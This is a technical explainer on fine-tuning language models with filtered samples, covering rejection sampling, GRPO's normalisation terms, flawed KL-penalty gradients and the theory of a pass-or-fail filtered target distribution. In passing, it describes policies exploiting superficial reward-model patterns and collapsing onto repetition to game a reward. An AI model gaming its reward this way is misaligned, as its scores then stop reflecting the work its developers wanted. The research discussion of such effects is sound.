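# Why language model training recipes are called hacky, and what theory supports fine-tuning on filtered samples

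## How language models are trained, and what filtering adds

Filtered fine-tuning, also known as rejection sampling fine-tuning, uses a language model's own output to improve it. Developers sample responses from the model, score them, discard the ones that score badly, and train the model to make the rest more probable. The method is widely used, but Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, finds no agreed explanation of why it works so well. Most of the method's parts come from ordinary language model training.

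### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model takes in some text and returns a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, uses a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens as an example, so the output at each step is 32,000 numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. To generate a response, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, runs the model again, and carries on until the response ends. The chain rule of probability then gives the probability of the whole response y to a prompt x:

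p(y | x) = p(t1 | x) × p(t2 | x, t1) × p(t3 | x, t1, t2) × …

where t1, t2 and so on are the tokens of y. These products get small very quickly. If all 32,000 tokens were equally likely at every step, any particular nine-token sentence would have a probability of about 3 × 10^-41. Training code therefore works with log-probabilities, which add where probabilities multiply.

A language model defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, so "the model can solve this problem" is a claim about how often a sampled response is correct. For a fixed prompt, a(y) is the probability of response y under the base model. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under discussion, and it may already have gone through several rounds of training. The policy is the model being trained, also treated as a distribution. When fine-tuning starts from the base model, the two are identical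 at the first step and then diverge.

### Pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of each next token in a very large body of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens for DeepSeek's V4 models. The resulting model is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions, because a question can plausibly be followed by a list of more questions.

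Post-training covers everything after that. Its simplest component is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good responses and minimise

loss = −(average of log p(y | x) over the examples).

As Patel points out, this is the same loss as in pre-training. The dataset is much smaller and of higher quality, but it is expensive because people have to write the responses.

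Judging a response is usually easier than writing one, and the rest of post-training relies heavily on this. A reward is a number that scores a response. It can come from a reward model, a network that developers train on human comparisons between pairs of responses. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, trained one on a public dataset in which each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response, and it reached a validation accuracy of 75.48%. The model disagreed with the human label on about one pair in four, so when a procedure keeps "the best" response, it may not be the one a person would choose.

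For some tasks, a verifier can replace the reward model. A verifier gives a response 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it fails, for instance by running unit tests on a program or comparing a final answer with a known one. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, compares three kinds of reward. Rule-based rewards are precise but cover only what a deterministic rule can express. Learned reward models cover more, but training against them more easily produces responses that exploit superficial patterns in the scoring. Generative reward models, which are language models that write out an evaluation, are harder to exploit but noisier.

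Reinforcement learning (RL) trains on the scores directly. Its usual objective is expected reward, the average score of a response drawn from the policy:

expected reward = Σ p(y) r(y), summed over all responses y.

If a verifier assigns each response a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is the pass rate, the probability that a single sampled response passes. A1 is the base model's pass rate.

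That sum has too many possible responses to compute, so policy-gradient methods estimate its slope from a sample of responses, changing the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which both DeepSeek and the GLM-5 developers build on, first takes the rewards of all responses sampled for the same prompt, subtracts their mean from each, and divides by their standard deviation. Responses with below-average rewards then become less probable. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older policy-gradient method, typically uses an additional network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward.

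### The filtered fine-tuning loop

Filtered fine-tuning combines the scores used in RL with the loss used in SFT. RAFT (Reward rAnked FineTuning) is a convenient example because Dong and colleagues describe the whole procedure. The steps below are slightly finer than theirs.

1. Draw a batch of b prompts and sample K responses to each from the current model.
2. Score every response with the reward model.
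3. For each prompt, keep the response with the highest reward and discard the other K − 1.
4. Fine-tune the current model on the b prompts and their kept responses, maximising log-likelihood exactly as in SFT.
5. Return to step 1 with the updated model, and stop once the reward has converged.

The few settings to choose are b, K, and the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the responses are. Lambert reports that successful implementations have drawn 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, commonly at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0.

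Dong and colleagues aim to maximise expected reward. A model that could represent any distribution would do this by putting probability 1 on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Finding that response would require searching every possible output, so they use the best of K samples instead. They draw new samples each round because a fixed dataset helps only to the extent that it covers what the optimal policy would do, and because an improving model produces better candidates. This reasoning is sensible, but step 4 maximises the likelihood of the selected text, not expected reward, and connecting the two requires a separate argument.

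Much of RAFT's appeal was practical. PPO typically keeps four models in memory at once: the policy, a frozen reference copy, the critic and the reward model. RAFT separates sampling, scoring and training, so a developer can load one model at a time. Ranking also makes RAFT insensitive to the scale of the reward, since doubling every score leaves the same response on top.

Other versions change the selection rule. Lambert describes taking the top responses across the whole batch instead of the best one for each prompt. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four responses each, the five best responses overall include two for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best response scored only 0.6. Selecting across the batch gives a higher average reward but less training on hard prompts.

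A verifier may give no ranking of samples, so the natural rule is to keep every sample that passes. A prompt whose samples all fail then drops out of the training set, whereas RAFT would keep the best of them. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about weather data by writing and running code, and it gives a rule of this kind. An attempt had to earn full credit from the verifier, call the required tool, and finish in a valid format. A model with 4 billion parameters met the verifier and tool conditions on 31.7% of attempts, and one with 27 billion did so on 55.0%. The developers then kept at most two attempts per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, fewer turns and shorter responses, so the kept set is not a representative sample of the model's correct answers.

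### Which current models use it

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls fine-tuning on filtered samples standard for training agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task over many steps. Reports from 2025 and 2026 support this, though they rarely describe filtering used alone.

The best-known case is DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. According to the *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) report, the developers sampled several responses per prompt from a checkpoint that had already been through RL. They kept only correct responses whose reasoning had no mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples. They added about 200,000 other examples, fine-tuned on the combined set, and then ran another round of RL. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement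 learning* that the score on Aider-Polyglot, a coding benchmark, rose from 25.6 before the fine-tuning stage to 44.8 after it. They credit the non-reasoning and code-engineering data for the gain, so it is weak evidence about the filter.

Several later pipelines also fine-tune on filtered samples. The *GLM-5* developers used expert RL and rejection sampling to improve their SFT data for coding and agent tasks. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes adding successful attempts from preliminary RL runs to the SFT data. The developers of *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a vision-language model for physical-world agents, did this fine-tuning between two rounds of RL. They sampled four responses per query, required a correct final answer, and retrained from the pre-training checkpoint instead of continuing from the RL model.

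Sometimes the samples come from a different model. To build an agent that operates phones, computers and websites, *MintAct* (2026) trained a separate RL specialist for each domain, filtered the specialists' attempts with a judge model, and fine-tuned a single model on the successes. *Marathoner* (2026), also on agents, ran Kimi K3 on 53,000 tasks through three software harnesses, kept the roughly 41,000 runs that passed every unit test, and trained the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on them. The filter then acts on Kimi K3's distribution, so results that assume a model trains on its own samples do not carry over automatically.

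*DeepSeek-V4* also trains specialists, with fine-tuning and then GRPO, but combines them through on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the text and the teachers' probabilities provide the training signal.

### Entropy, pass@k and KL divergence

Expected reward does not register whether a model has one way of answering a question or fifty. Entropy does, at least roughly:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y).

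A model that splits its probability evenly between two responses has entropy log 2, or 0.693 using natural logarithms. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.056, and if they are 1 and 0, it is zero. Entropy doesn't measure quality, so a model can have high entropy by spreading its probability over many wrong responses.

A more task-related measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses passes. For a single prompt with pass rate s and independent samples,

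pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k.

A pass rate of 0.1 gives a pass@10 of about 0.65. Models with the same average pass rate over several prompts can have different averages at higher k. For example, if one model passes each of two prompts half the time, and another always passes the first prompt and never the second, both average 0.5 at k = 1. At k = 10, the first model averages 0.999 and the second model still averages 0.5. The *K2-V2* (2025) report uses pass@k to assess how much further RL could improve a model after SFT.

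The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ).

KL divergence is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because it averages over responses drawn from the first distribution. Forward KL is KL(target, policy), and reverse KL is KL(policy, target).

Take two possible responses. The target gives each of them 0.5, and the policy gives them 0.99 and 0.01.

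Forward KL = 0.5 log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614

Reverse KL = 0.99 log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.5) = 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.637

The policy gives a probability of only 0.01 to a response that the target produces half the time. Forward KL weights this mismatch by the target's 0.5, so the mismatch contributes heavily, while reverse KL weights it by the policy's 0.01. If the policy's 0.01 shrinks to zero, forward KL goes to infinity, but reverse KL rises only to 0.693. Swapping the two distributions swaps the two KL values. If the target's probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 and the policy's are 0.5 each, the policy puts half its probability on a response the target rarely produces, and reverse KL is the larger of the two, at 1.614.

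Both directions turn up in training. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, write out the standard identity for pre-training and SFT:

loss = KL(data, model) + H(data).

Minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising forward KL with the data as the target, because the entropy of the data does not depend on the model's parameters. RL often uses reverse KL instead. KL-regularised RL maximises expected reward minus β times KL(policy, base model), where β sets the strength of the penalty. RAFT can optionally subtract β log(policy probability / initial model probability) from each response's reward before ranking the responses. Dong and colleagues chose this direction because it discourages the policy from producing responses that the initial model would almost never give.

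### A five-response example

The calculations below use an invented example. For one prompt, the base model can give only five responses, and a verifier passes three of them.

| Response | Base probability a(y) | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.10 | pass |
| y2 | 0.22 | pass |
| y3 | 0.18 | pass |
| y4 | 0.25 | fail |
| y5 | 0.25 | fail |

The pass rate A1 is 0.10 + 0.22 + 0.18 = 0.5.

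## Why training recipes are called hacky

In the five-response example, a developer who filters the samples keeps y1, y2 and y3 and trains on them. Suppose the training works perfectly, so the model never gives the two failing responses. The new model could keep the passing responses in their old proportions, give each a probability of one third, or answer y2 every time. All three models have a pass rate of 1, so they have the same expected reward, and the instruction to sample, filter and fine-tune does not specify which one training should produce.

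People who call training recipes hacky usually mean that developers adopted them because they worked and explained them later, if at all. The word can refer to four different problems: a recipe has no stated target, it contains terms that someone added to keep training stable and justified afterwards, its stages optimise different things, or people credit its results to the wrong component.

### No stated target

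Lambert finds that rejection sampling has neither a "canonical implementation" nor an agreed explanation. Developers apply it after instruction tuning, RL, or RL with a verifier. There is little published guidance on which prompts to use, how to choose the reward model, or where in the pipeline the stage belongs. Lambert leaves many of these choices to ablations, which are experiments that change or remove one component at a time.

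In computational statistics, rejection sampling uses a proposal distribution that is easy to sample from to draw from a target distribution that is hard to sample from. It draws y from the proposal and accepts it with probability target(y) / (M × proposal(y)), where M is a constant large enough that the ratio never exceeds 1. The accepted draws follow the target exactly. The language model method of the same name is less exact. Lambert describes its target as "high-quality completions to prompts", which doesn't specify a probability for each completion.

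The lack of a target matters when two versions of the recipe disagree. Selecting samples per prompt and selecting them across the batch produce different training sets, but there is no basis for calling either one a mistake. They can only be compared on benchmarks. Lambert cites attempts to formalise the method, including RAFT, so the complaint applies more to common practice than to every paper.

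### Normalisation terms in GRPO

GRPO is the best-documented case of a training recipe that included terms before anyone had justified them. It computes a response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Apart from the clipping that limits each update, GRPO then multiplies the advantage by the gradient of each token's log-probability, sums over the response's tokens, and divides by the response's length.

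*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the policy gradient for expected reward and shows that it includes neither of GRPO's divisions, by response length and by the standard deviation of a question's rewards. Subtracting the group's mean reward is harmless because it only scales the average gradient by a constant. The divisions change what the update optimises, because length varies between responses and the standard deviation varies between questions.

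Take groups of eight responses with pass-or-fail rewards.

| Passing responses | Advantage of a pass, divided | Advantage of a pass, undivided | Sum of absolute advantages, divided | Sum of absolute advantages, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | 0.875 | 5.29 | 1.75 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 8.00 | 4.00 |

Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards creates a bias toward very easy and very hard prompts, but a milder one than *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, implies. The guide states that these prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones. That is true of the lone passing response to a hard prompt (2.65 against 1.00), but not of the group as a whole. The division raises the hard prompt's total weight from 0.44 to 0.66 times that of the evenly split prompt.

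Dividing by length has a simpler effect. A failing response in the first group has an advantage of −0.378, which works out to a penalty of 0.0038 per token if the response is 100 tokens long and 0.00038 if it is 1,000. Long wrong answers are therefore penalized less per token than short ones, and short correct answers are reinforced more per token than long ones.

Liu and colleagues removed both terms, dividing by a constant instead of the response length, and called the result Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with each version. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after reward gains had slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made incorrect answers on the test benchmarks much shorter. It used fewer tokens while maintaining accuracy, but the researchers do not claim that it made the model better at mathematics.

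Liu and colleagues also checked five open-source implementations of PPO. The published PPO formula doesn't divide by length, but all five implementations do, and this mismatch predates GRPO. They guess that the division came from pre-training code, where every sequence has the same length, so averaging over tokens only divides by a constant. Someone probably carried that line over to RL, where lengths vary.

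Later work has both explained and complicated the correction:

- *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) connects the standard-deviation division to a known statistical transform of the pass rate, a rationale that appeared after the term was in wide use.
- The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that Dr. GRPO's advantage equals that of an older method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), up to a factor of J/(J − 1) for J samples. With eight samples the factor is 8/7.
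- *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) identifies a bias that rescaling does not remove. Groups in which every response passes or every response fails give no signal, and the remaining groups are unrepresentative. If the true pass rate is 10%, about 43% of groups of eight contain no pass, and the groups that remain have an average pass rate of 17.6%.
- *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that omitting the standard deviation can shrink the loss almost threefold for groups of eight, while omitting the length can enlarge it by a factor of 1,000 to 30,000. A careless correction therefore also changes the scale of the updates, which makes before-and-after comparisons hard to read.

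### KL penalties and their gradients

Recipes also differ on whether to penalise distance from the base model. GRPO includes a KL penalty, but Liu and colleagues set it to zero. They reason that the penalty keeps the policy where a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based verifier doesn't lose accuracy as the policy moves away from the base model. Dropping the penalty also frees the memory used by the reference copy of the model. Others keep it for different reasons, to prevent forgetting or drift in the model's language.

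Where developers did keep the penalty, many of them implemented a different one. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found the problem in the TRL and Open Instruct code libraries and in GRPO's published pseudocode. KL(policy, base model) is an average over the policy's own samples, so a program can estimate it by averaging

K1 = log( policy probability / base probability ).

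The estimate is correct on average. Training needs its gradient, however, and changing the parameters changes both the log-ratio and the samples. Automatic differentiation sees only the log-ratio. Writing p for the policy, the average gradient it returns is

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A penalty coded this way adds noise and, on average, nothing else.

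GRPO uses a less noisy estimate, K3, which adds (base probability / policy probability) − 1 to K1. The extra term averages zero, so the value is still correct, but the term's gradient is the gradient of KL(base model, policy), the divergence in the other direction. Tang and Munos call the resulting regularisation "completely incidental", since it comes entirely from a term meant to reduce noise.

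In the five-response example, suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and β = 0.1. Under the intended objective, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to a(y) exp(reward/β), so the failing responses have a total probability of 0.000045. With the KL reversed, Tang and Munos's formula for the best policy gives them a total of 0.0475, about a thousand times as much. Real models are more complicated because the code applies the estimate token by token, and the result is not the gradient of any divergence between whole responses.

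In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) measured the consequences by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. They put each estimate either in the loss, where the program differentiates it, or in the reward, where it counts as part of the score in the policy gradient.

| Estimate and position | Correct gradient on average? | Training |
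|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward | yes | stable |
| K1 in loss | no | unstable in several runs |
| K3 in reward | no | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in loss (GRPO's choice) | no | stable |

At β = 0.05, the correct version of the penalty beat GRPO's version. For Qwen, the average relative gain was 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on science questions. For Llama, it was 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on science. The penalty's strength, as well as its correctness, may explain some of these gains, because larger β hurt both versions and, in the example above, the reversed KL restrains the policy more at the same β. In a further test on predicting program inputs and outputs, training with no KL penalty did best.

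*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a fix that keeps K3's value but replaces its gradient with that of a third estimate, half the squared log-ratio. This estimate of KL is biased, but its gradient is correct when the samples come from the current policy.

### Credit to the wrong component

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL directly on a pre-trained model, became known for its "Aha moment", when the model starts to question and revise its own reasoning. Many readers credited RL, but in an early post, *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported the behaviour at epoch 0, before any RL, in the base models that smaller replications used. In a later paper, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, they gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model behind R1-Zero, and found responses containing "Aha", "wait"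 and attempts to verify the problem. RL made self-reflection more frequent, but responses with it were not necessarily more accurate.

The increase in response length during training is another example. At least part of it may come from GRPO dividing each response's loss by its length, though researchers often read it as a sign of developing reasoning skill.

In a third case, the size of the gain from RL depended heavily on the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five mathematics benchmarks. The model averaged 33.1% when prompted with the bare question, but only 7.9% with the prompt template from the R1 work. Given a suitable set of training questions, RL brought it to about 40% from either starting point. The gain was therefore about 32 points with the template and about 7 without it, and most of the larger gain was recovery from a badly matched prompt.

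Filtered fine-tuning is open to the same error, since training on any of the model's own answers might improve its formatting or make it more likely to finish its answers. To control for this, Lambert's companion code pairs each run on reward-selected responses with a run on randomly selected ones. If the first run does not beat the second, the selection did not help.

### Stages with different objectives

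A pipeline like DeepSeek-R1's, which goes from RL to fine-tuning on filtered samples and back to RL, changes objective twice. Even the standard way of learning from human preferences, fitting a reward model and then running RL against it, changes objective once. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows that fitting the reward model minimises a forward KL divergence, from the data to the reward model, while the RL stage minimises a reverse KL divergence, from the policy to the distribution that the reward model defines.

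It is odd that training a reward model and then sampling from the policy helps. The reward model is computed from the preference data, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot contain more information about human preferences than the data does. Sampling from the policy adds no such information either, because the reward model labels the samples. A developer could skip both steps and fit the policy to the preferences directly, as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does by raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference model.

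Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the two routes end in the same place. The simplest version of the argument has no reference model:

1. Assume that the probability of people preferring response 1 to response 2 is σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and fit the reward r to the data by maximum likelihood.
2. Alternatively, let a response's reward be its log-probability under a policy, and fit the policy by the same criterion.
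3. If both searches cover the same set of functions and both succeed, they find the same function, so r(y) = log p(y) for the fitted policy p.
4. RL with a bonus for entropy produces a policy proportional to exp(r(y)). By step 3 that is p(y), which the direct route had already found.

The experiments contradict the theorem. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using about 93,000 prompts with preference pairs. They used DPO for both offline and online training to keep the comparison fair. The offline version trained on the human pairs. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same pairs, and trained on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, a gap that stayed roughly constant across dataset sizes. A round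 of online training also improved models already trained with offline DPO, without any new human data.

The researchers then went through the available explanations.

| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it as the whole story |
|---|---|
| The policy's own samples are intrinsically more useful | Their labels come from a reward model that learned from the old data, so they carry no new preference information |
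| Online methods stay closer to the reference model | Both sides used the same regulariser and the gap remained |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the online training set barely changed the win rate |
| Reward models benefit more from varied data | Online training still helped when all the data came from one policy |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | They do, but they are also more accurate on familiar ones, which itself needs explaining |

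The paper's explanation is that checking can be easier to learn than generating. A reward model for summaries may only need to learn a fairly simple rule, but a policy has to learn which token to write at every point of every summary. Fitting the reward model first finds a simple rule, and RL then considers only policies that are optimal for simple rules. Fitting the policy directly requires searching all policies with the same data. Consistent with this explanation, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several samples almost as well as reward models of the same size as the policy.

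If this explanation is right, online training's advantage should vanish when generating is no harder than checking. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They asked for two-word summaries, which leave almost no sequence to plan, and online training raised the win rate by at most about 1 point. They also replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap with a reference summary. A checker then has to know the reference, and anyone who knows it can write it out. Online training gave no improvement in this test, although an extra pass of offline training gave a small one, so there was room to improve.

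These are good tests, but they cover only one task and one family of fairly small models. Very short summaries may also leave any method less room to improve. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others.

The puzzle is also weaker when a verifier does the filtering. Running unit tests on a new program produces a fact that was not in the training data. In the five-response example, where half the samples pass, each check gives one bit of information. A reliable verifier therefore gives filtered fine-tuning a source of information that a learned reward model does not.

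### The case for tuning by experiment

Developers can reply that a method tuned by experiment needs no derivation, and some evidence supports them. GRPO trains stably even though its KL term has the wrong gradient, and correcting its normalisation left accuracy about the same. The equivalence theorem of Swamy and colleagues is valid, but a developer who relied on it would have chosen the worse method. *What Broke & Why* recommends choosing among GRPO variants by symptom, and suggests Dr. GRPO when responses get longer but accuracy does not rise. Engineers in other fields also work this way.

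An experiment supports a recipe only under the conditions tested, and it can mislead even there. Shah and colleagues found that when K1 is put in the loss, the runs that stay stable perform about as well as training with no penalty. A developer who tried several values of β this way would conclude that KL regularisation makes no difference, even though the code never applied any. Conditions also change between small tests and large runs, which commonly use samples from an out-of-date copy of the policy. Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty could stabilise training in that case, so a team that dropped the penalty after small tests might need it again.

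Tuning is enough to justify using a recipe in the settings where someone has tested it, but tuning alone is not enough to explain the result or predict what will happen with a different model or verifier.

### Four tests

Four questions make the complaint specific enough to check.

1. **Is the target named?** There should be a formula that gives every response a probability, or at least a quantity to maximise. "High-quality completions" does not qualify.
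2. **Is the measure of fit named?** If the model can match the target exactly, forward and reverse KL agree on the answer. Under misspecification, when no setting of the parameters reproduces the target, they can favour very different models.
3. **Is there a guarantee?** A useful one states what will improve and under which conditions, for instance that the pass rate cannot fall if the verifier makes no errors and the fit is exact. Someone should be able to check whether the conditions hold.
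4. **Does the code do what the derivation says?** On a problem small enough to list every response, a developer can compute the exact gradient and compare it with the average gradient from the program. Tang and Munos exposed the faulty KL terms this way.

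## The distribution that a pass-or-fail filter defines

A pass-or-fail filter meets the first of these tests, because it defines a probability for every response. Let v(y) be 1 if response y passes the verifier and 0 if it fails. The filtered distribution is the base model conditioned on passing:

p*(y) = a(y) v(y) / A1.

In the five-response example, A1 is 0.5, so the formula doubles the probability of each passing response and gives the failing ones zero. The new probabilities are 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0. Response y2 is still 2.2 times as likely as y1, as it was under the base model.

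A developer can sample from p* without computing it by drawing responses from the base model and keeping those that pass. Each draw has probability a(y) v(y) of being y and passing, and a fraction A1 of all draws pass, so y makes up a fraction a(y) v(y) / A1 = p*(y) of the draws that pass. This is rejection sampling in the exact statistical sense. With M = 1/A1, the standard acceptance probability, target / (M × proposal), is 1 for every passing response and 0 for every failing one. Each accepted sample takes 1/A1 draws on average, which is two in the example and 100 for a prompt with a pass rate of 1%.

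The match is exact only if the developer keeps every passing sample or a random selection of them. Preferring shorter attempts, as in Zephyrus-R1, produces a different distribution, and so does best-of-n with a graded reward. At temperatures below 1, the samples come from a sharpened version of the base model, so the filter conditions that version. The distribution p* also depends on the verifier, so it includes any wrong answers that the verifier passes.

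### The closest distribution that always passes

Many distributions never produce a failing response, and p* is the one closest to the base model. To see this, take any always-passing distribution q. On the passing responses a(y) = A1 p*(y), so

KL(q, a) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / (A1 p*(y)) ) = KL(q, p*) − log A1.

The term −log A1 is the same for every q, while KL(q, p*) is zero if q equals p* and positive otherwise. The distance therefore has a unique minimum at p*, where it equals −log A1. Dymetman (2026) builds an analysis of pass-or-fail training on this property in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, which is also the source of the five probabilities in the example.

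The identity also ranks the other models that a developer could end up with after filtering.

| Model after training | Pass rate | KL(model, base model) | Excess over p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing responses in their old proportions (p*) | 1 | 0.693 | 0 |
| One third each | 1 | 0.745 | 0.052 |
| Always y2 | 1 | 1.514 | 0.821 |
| Always y1 | 1 | 2.303 | 1.609 |

These figures are in nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The divergence in the opposite direction, KL(a, q), can't distinguish between distributions q that always pass. It is infinite for all of them, because half of the base model's probability is on responses that q never produces.

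The value of −log A1 depends only on how often the base model already passes. It is 0.105 nats at a pass rate of 0.9 and 4.6 nats at a pass rate of 0.01. If the base model never passes, p* does not exist, so filtering defines no target.

### Why expected reward leaves a tie

Maximizing expected reward does not uniquely determine p*, because every distribution q that produces only passing responses has the same expected reward, Σ q(y) v(y) = 1. If two or more responses pass, there are infinitely many such distributions. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, performs gradient ascent on this objective, which Dymetman describes as completely flat across these distributions.

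If a reward has a single best response, the optimal policy is to give that response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that neither better exploration nor a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would prevent it, because the collapsed policy is the optimum. They also note that if several responses share the highest reward, the optimal policy puts probability only on those. A verifier that passes several responses therefore does not force the policy to collapse onto one of them.

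Policies can collapse even when the objective does not require it. Khalifa and colleagues (2021) gave a model a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Training on expected reward produced a low-entropy model that repeated the word as often as possible, even though extra mentions earned nothing. The objective did not penalize this drift, because every text containing the word earned the same reward.

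### Breaking the tie with a KL penalty

KL-regularised RL replaces expected reward with

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q, a).

The best q has an exact formula. Define the tilted distribution

t(y) = a(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ a(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives log(q(y)/t(y)) = log(q(y)/a(y)) − r(y)/β + log Z. Averaging both sides over draws from q gives

KL(q, t) = KL(q, a) − (expected reward)/β + log Z,

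and multiplying by β and rearranging gives

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q, t).

Since β log Z does not depend on q, the policy that maximises J is the one that minimises KL(q, t), namely t itself. Maximising a penalised reward and matching a target distribution are therefore the same problem. The identity also holds when q must come from a limited family of models, so maximising J over that family is a reverse KL fit to t.

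With a pass-or-fail reward, the formula multiplies every passing response by the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z, and every failing response by 1/Z. Proportions inside each group stay as they were. If μ is the pass rate of t, then

t = μ × (base model conditioned on passing) + (1 − μ) × (base model conditioned on failing),

and β affects nothing except μ. The five-response example shows the progression.

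| β | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 | y5 | Pass rate μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.100 | 0.220 | 0.180 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.322 | 0.263 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.731 |
| 0.455 | 0.180 | 0.396 | 0.324 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.900 |
| 0.2 | 0.199 | 0.437 | 0.358 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.993 |
| approaching 0 | 0.200 | 0.440 | 0.360 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As β goes to 0, exp(1/β) goes to infinity, μ goes to 1, and t approaches the filtered distribution. Dymetman proves several versions of this limit. One version, that KL(p*, t) goes to zero, appears to be new. Here it follows directly from KL(p*, t) = −log μ. KL(t, p*) is infinite at every positive β because t gives failing responses some probability.

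Letting β approach zero is different from setting it to zero, which removes the penalty and brings back the tie. For small positive β, p* still beats "always y2", but only by β × 0.821, which is 0.082 at β = 0.1 and 0.0008 at β = 0.001. In a noisy training run, a margin that small may have no effect. Recipes with no penalty, like the one Liu and colleagues used, have no margin, so the limit does not justify treating p* as their target. Such runs are common enough that RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* uses one to illustrate a healthy training curve.

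### Choosing β by the target pass rate

The value of β is hard to interpret by itself. For a pass-or-fail reward, its effect is easiest to see in odds, the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing. The tilt multiplies the odds by exp(1/β):

μ/(1 − μ) = exp(1/β) × A1/(1 − A1).

Solving for β gives the formula in Dymetman:

1/β = log( μ/(1 − μ) ) + log( (1 − A1)/A1 ).

Suppose a developer wants 90% of responses to pass. Dymetman calculates that this requires a β of 0.23 if the base pass rate is 0.1 and 0.45 if it is 0.5. If the base pass rate is already 0.9, no tilt is needed and β is infinite. The same β can therefore produce different pass rates with different base models, so Dymetman recommends specifying the target pass rate μ instead. The developer can estimate the base pass rate A1 by running the verifier on a batch of base-model samples, then solve for β.

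The same problem arises within a single training run, because prompts differ in difficulty but the run normally uses one β for all of them.

| Base pass rate A1 | β needed for μ = 0.9 | μ if β = 0.455 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.147 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.900 |
| 0.9 | infinite | 0.988 |

In KL-regularised RL, a β that gives a target pass rate of 90% on a medium prompt gives only 8% on a hard one. Filtered fine-tuning has a target pass rate of 100% on every prompt the base model can pass at all, so the two methods differ most on hard prompts.

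The KL cost of a tilted distribution also has a simple formula:

KL(t, a) = μ log(μ/A1) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − A1)).

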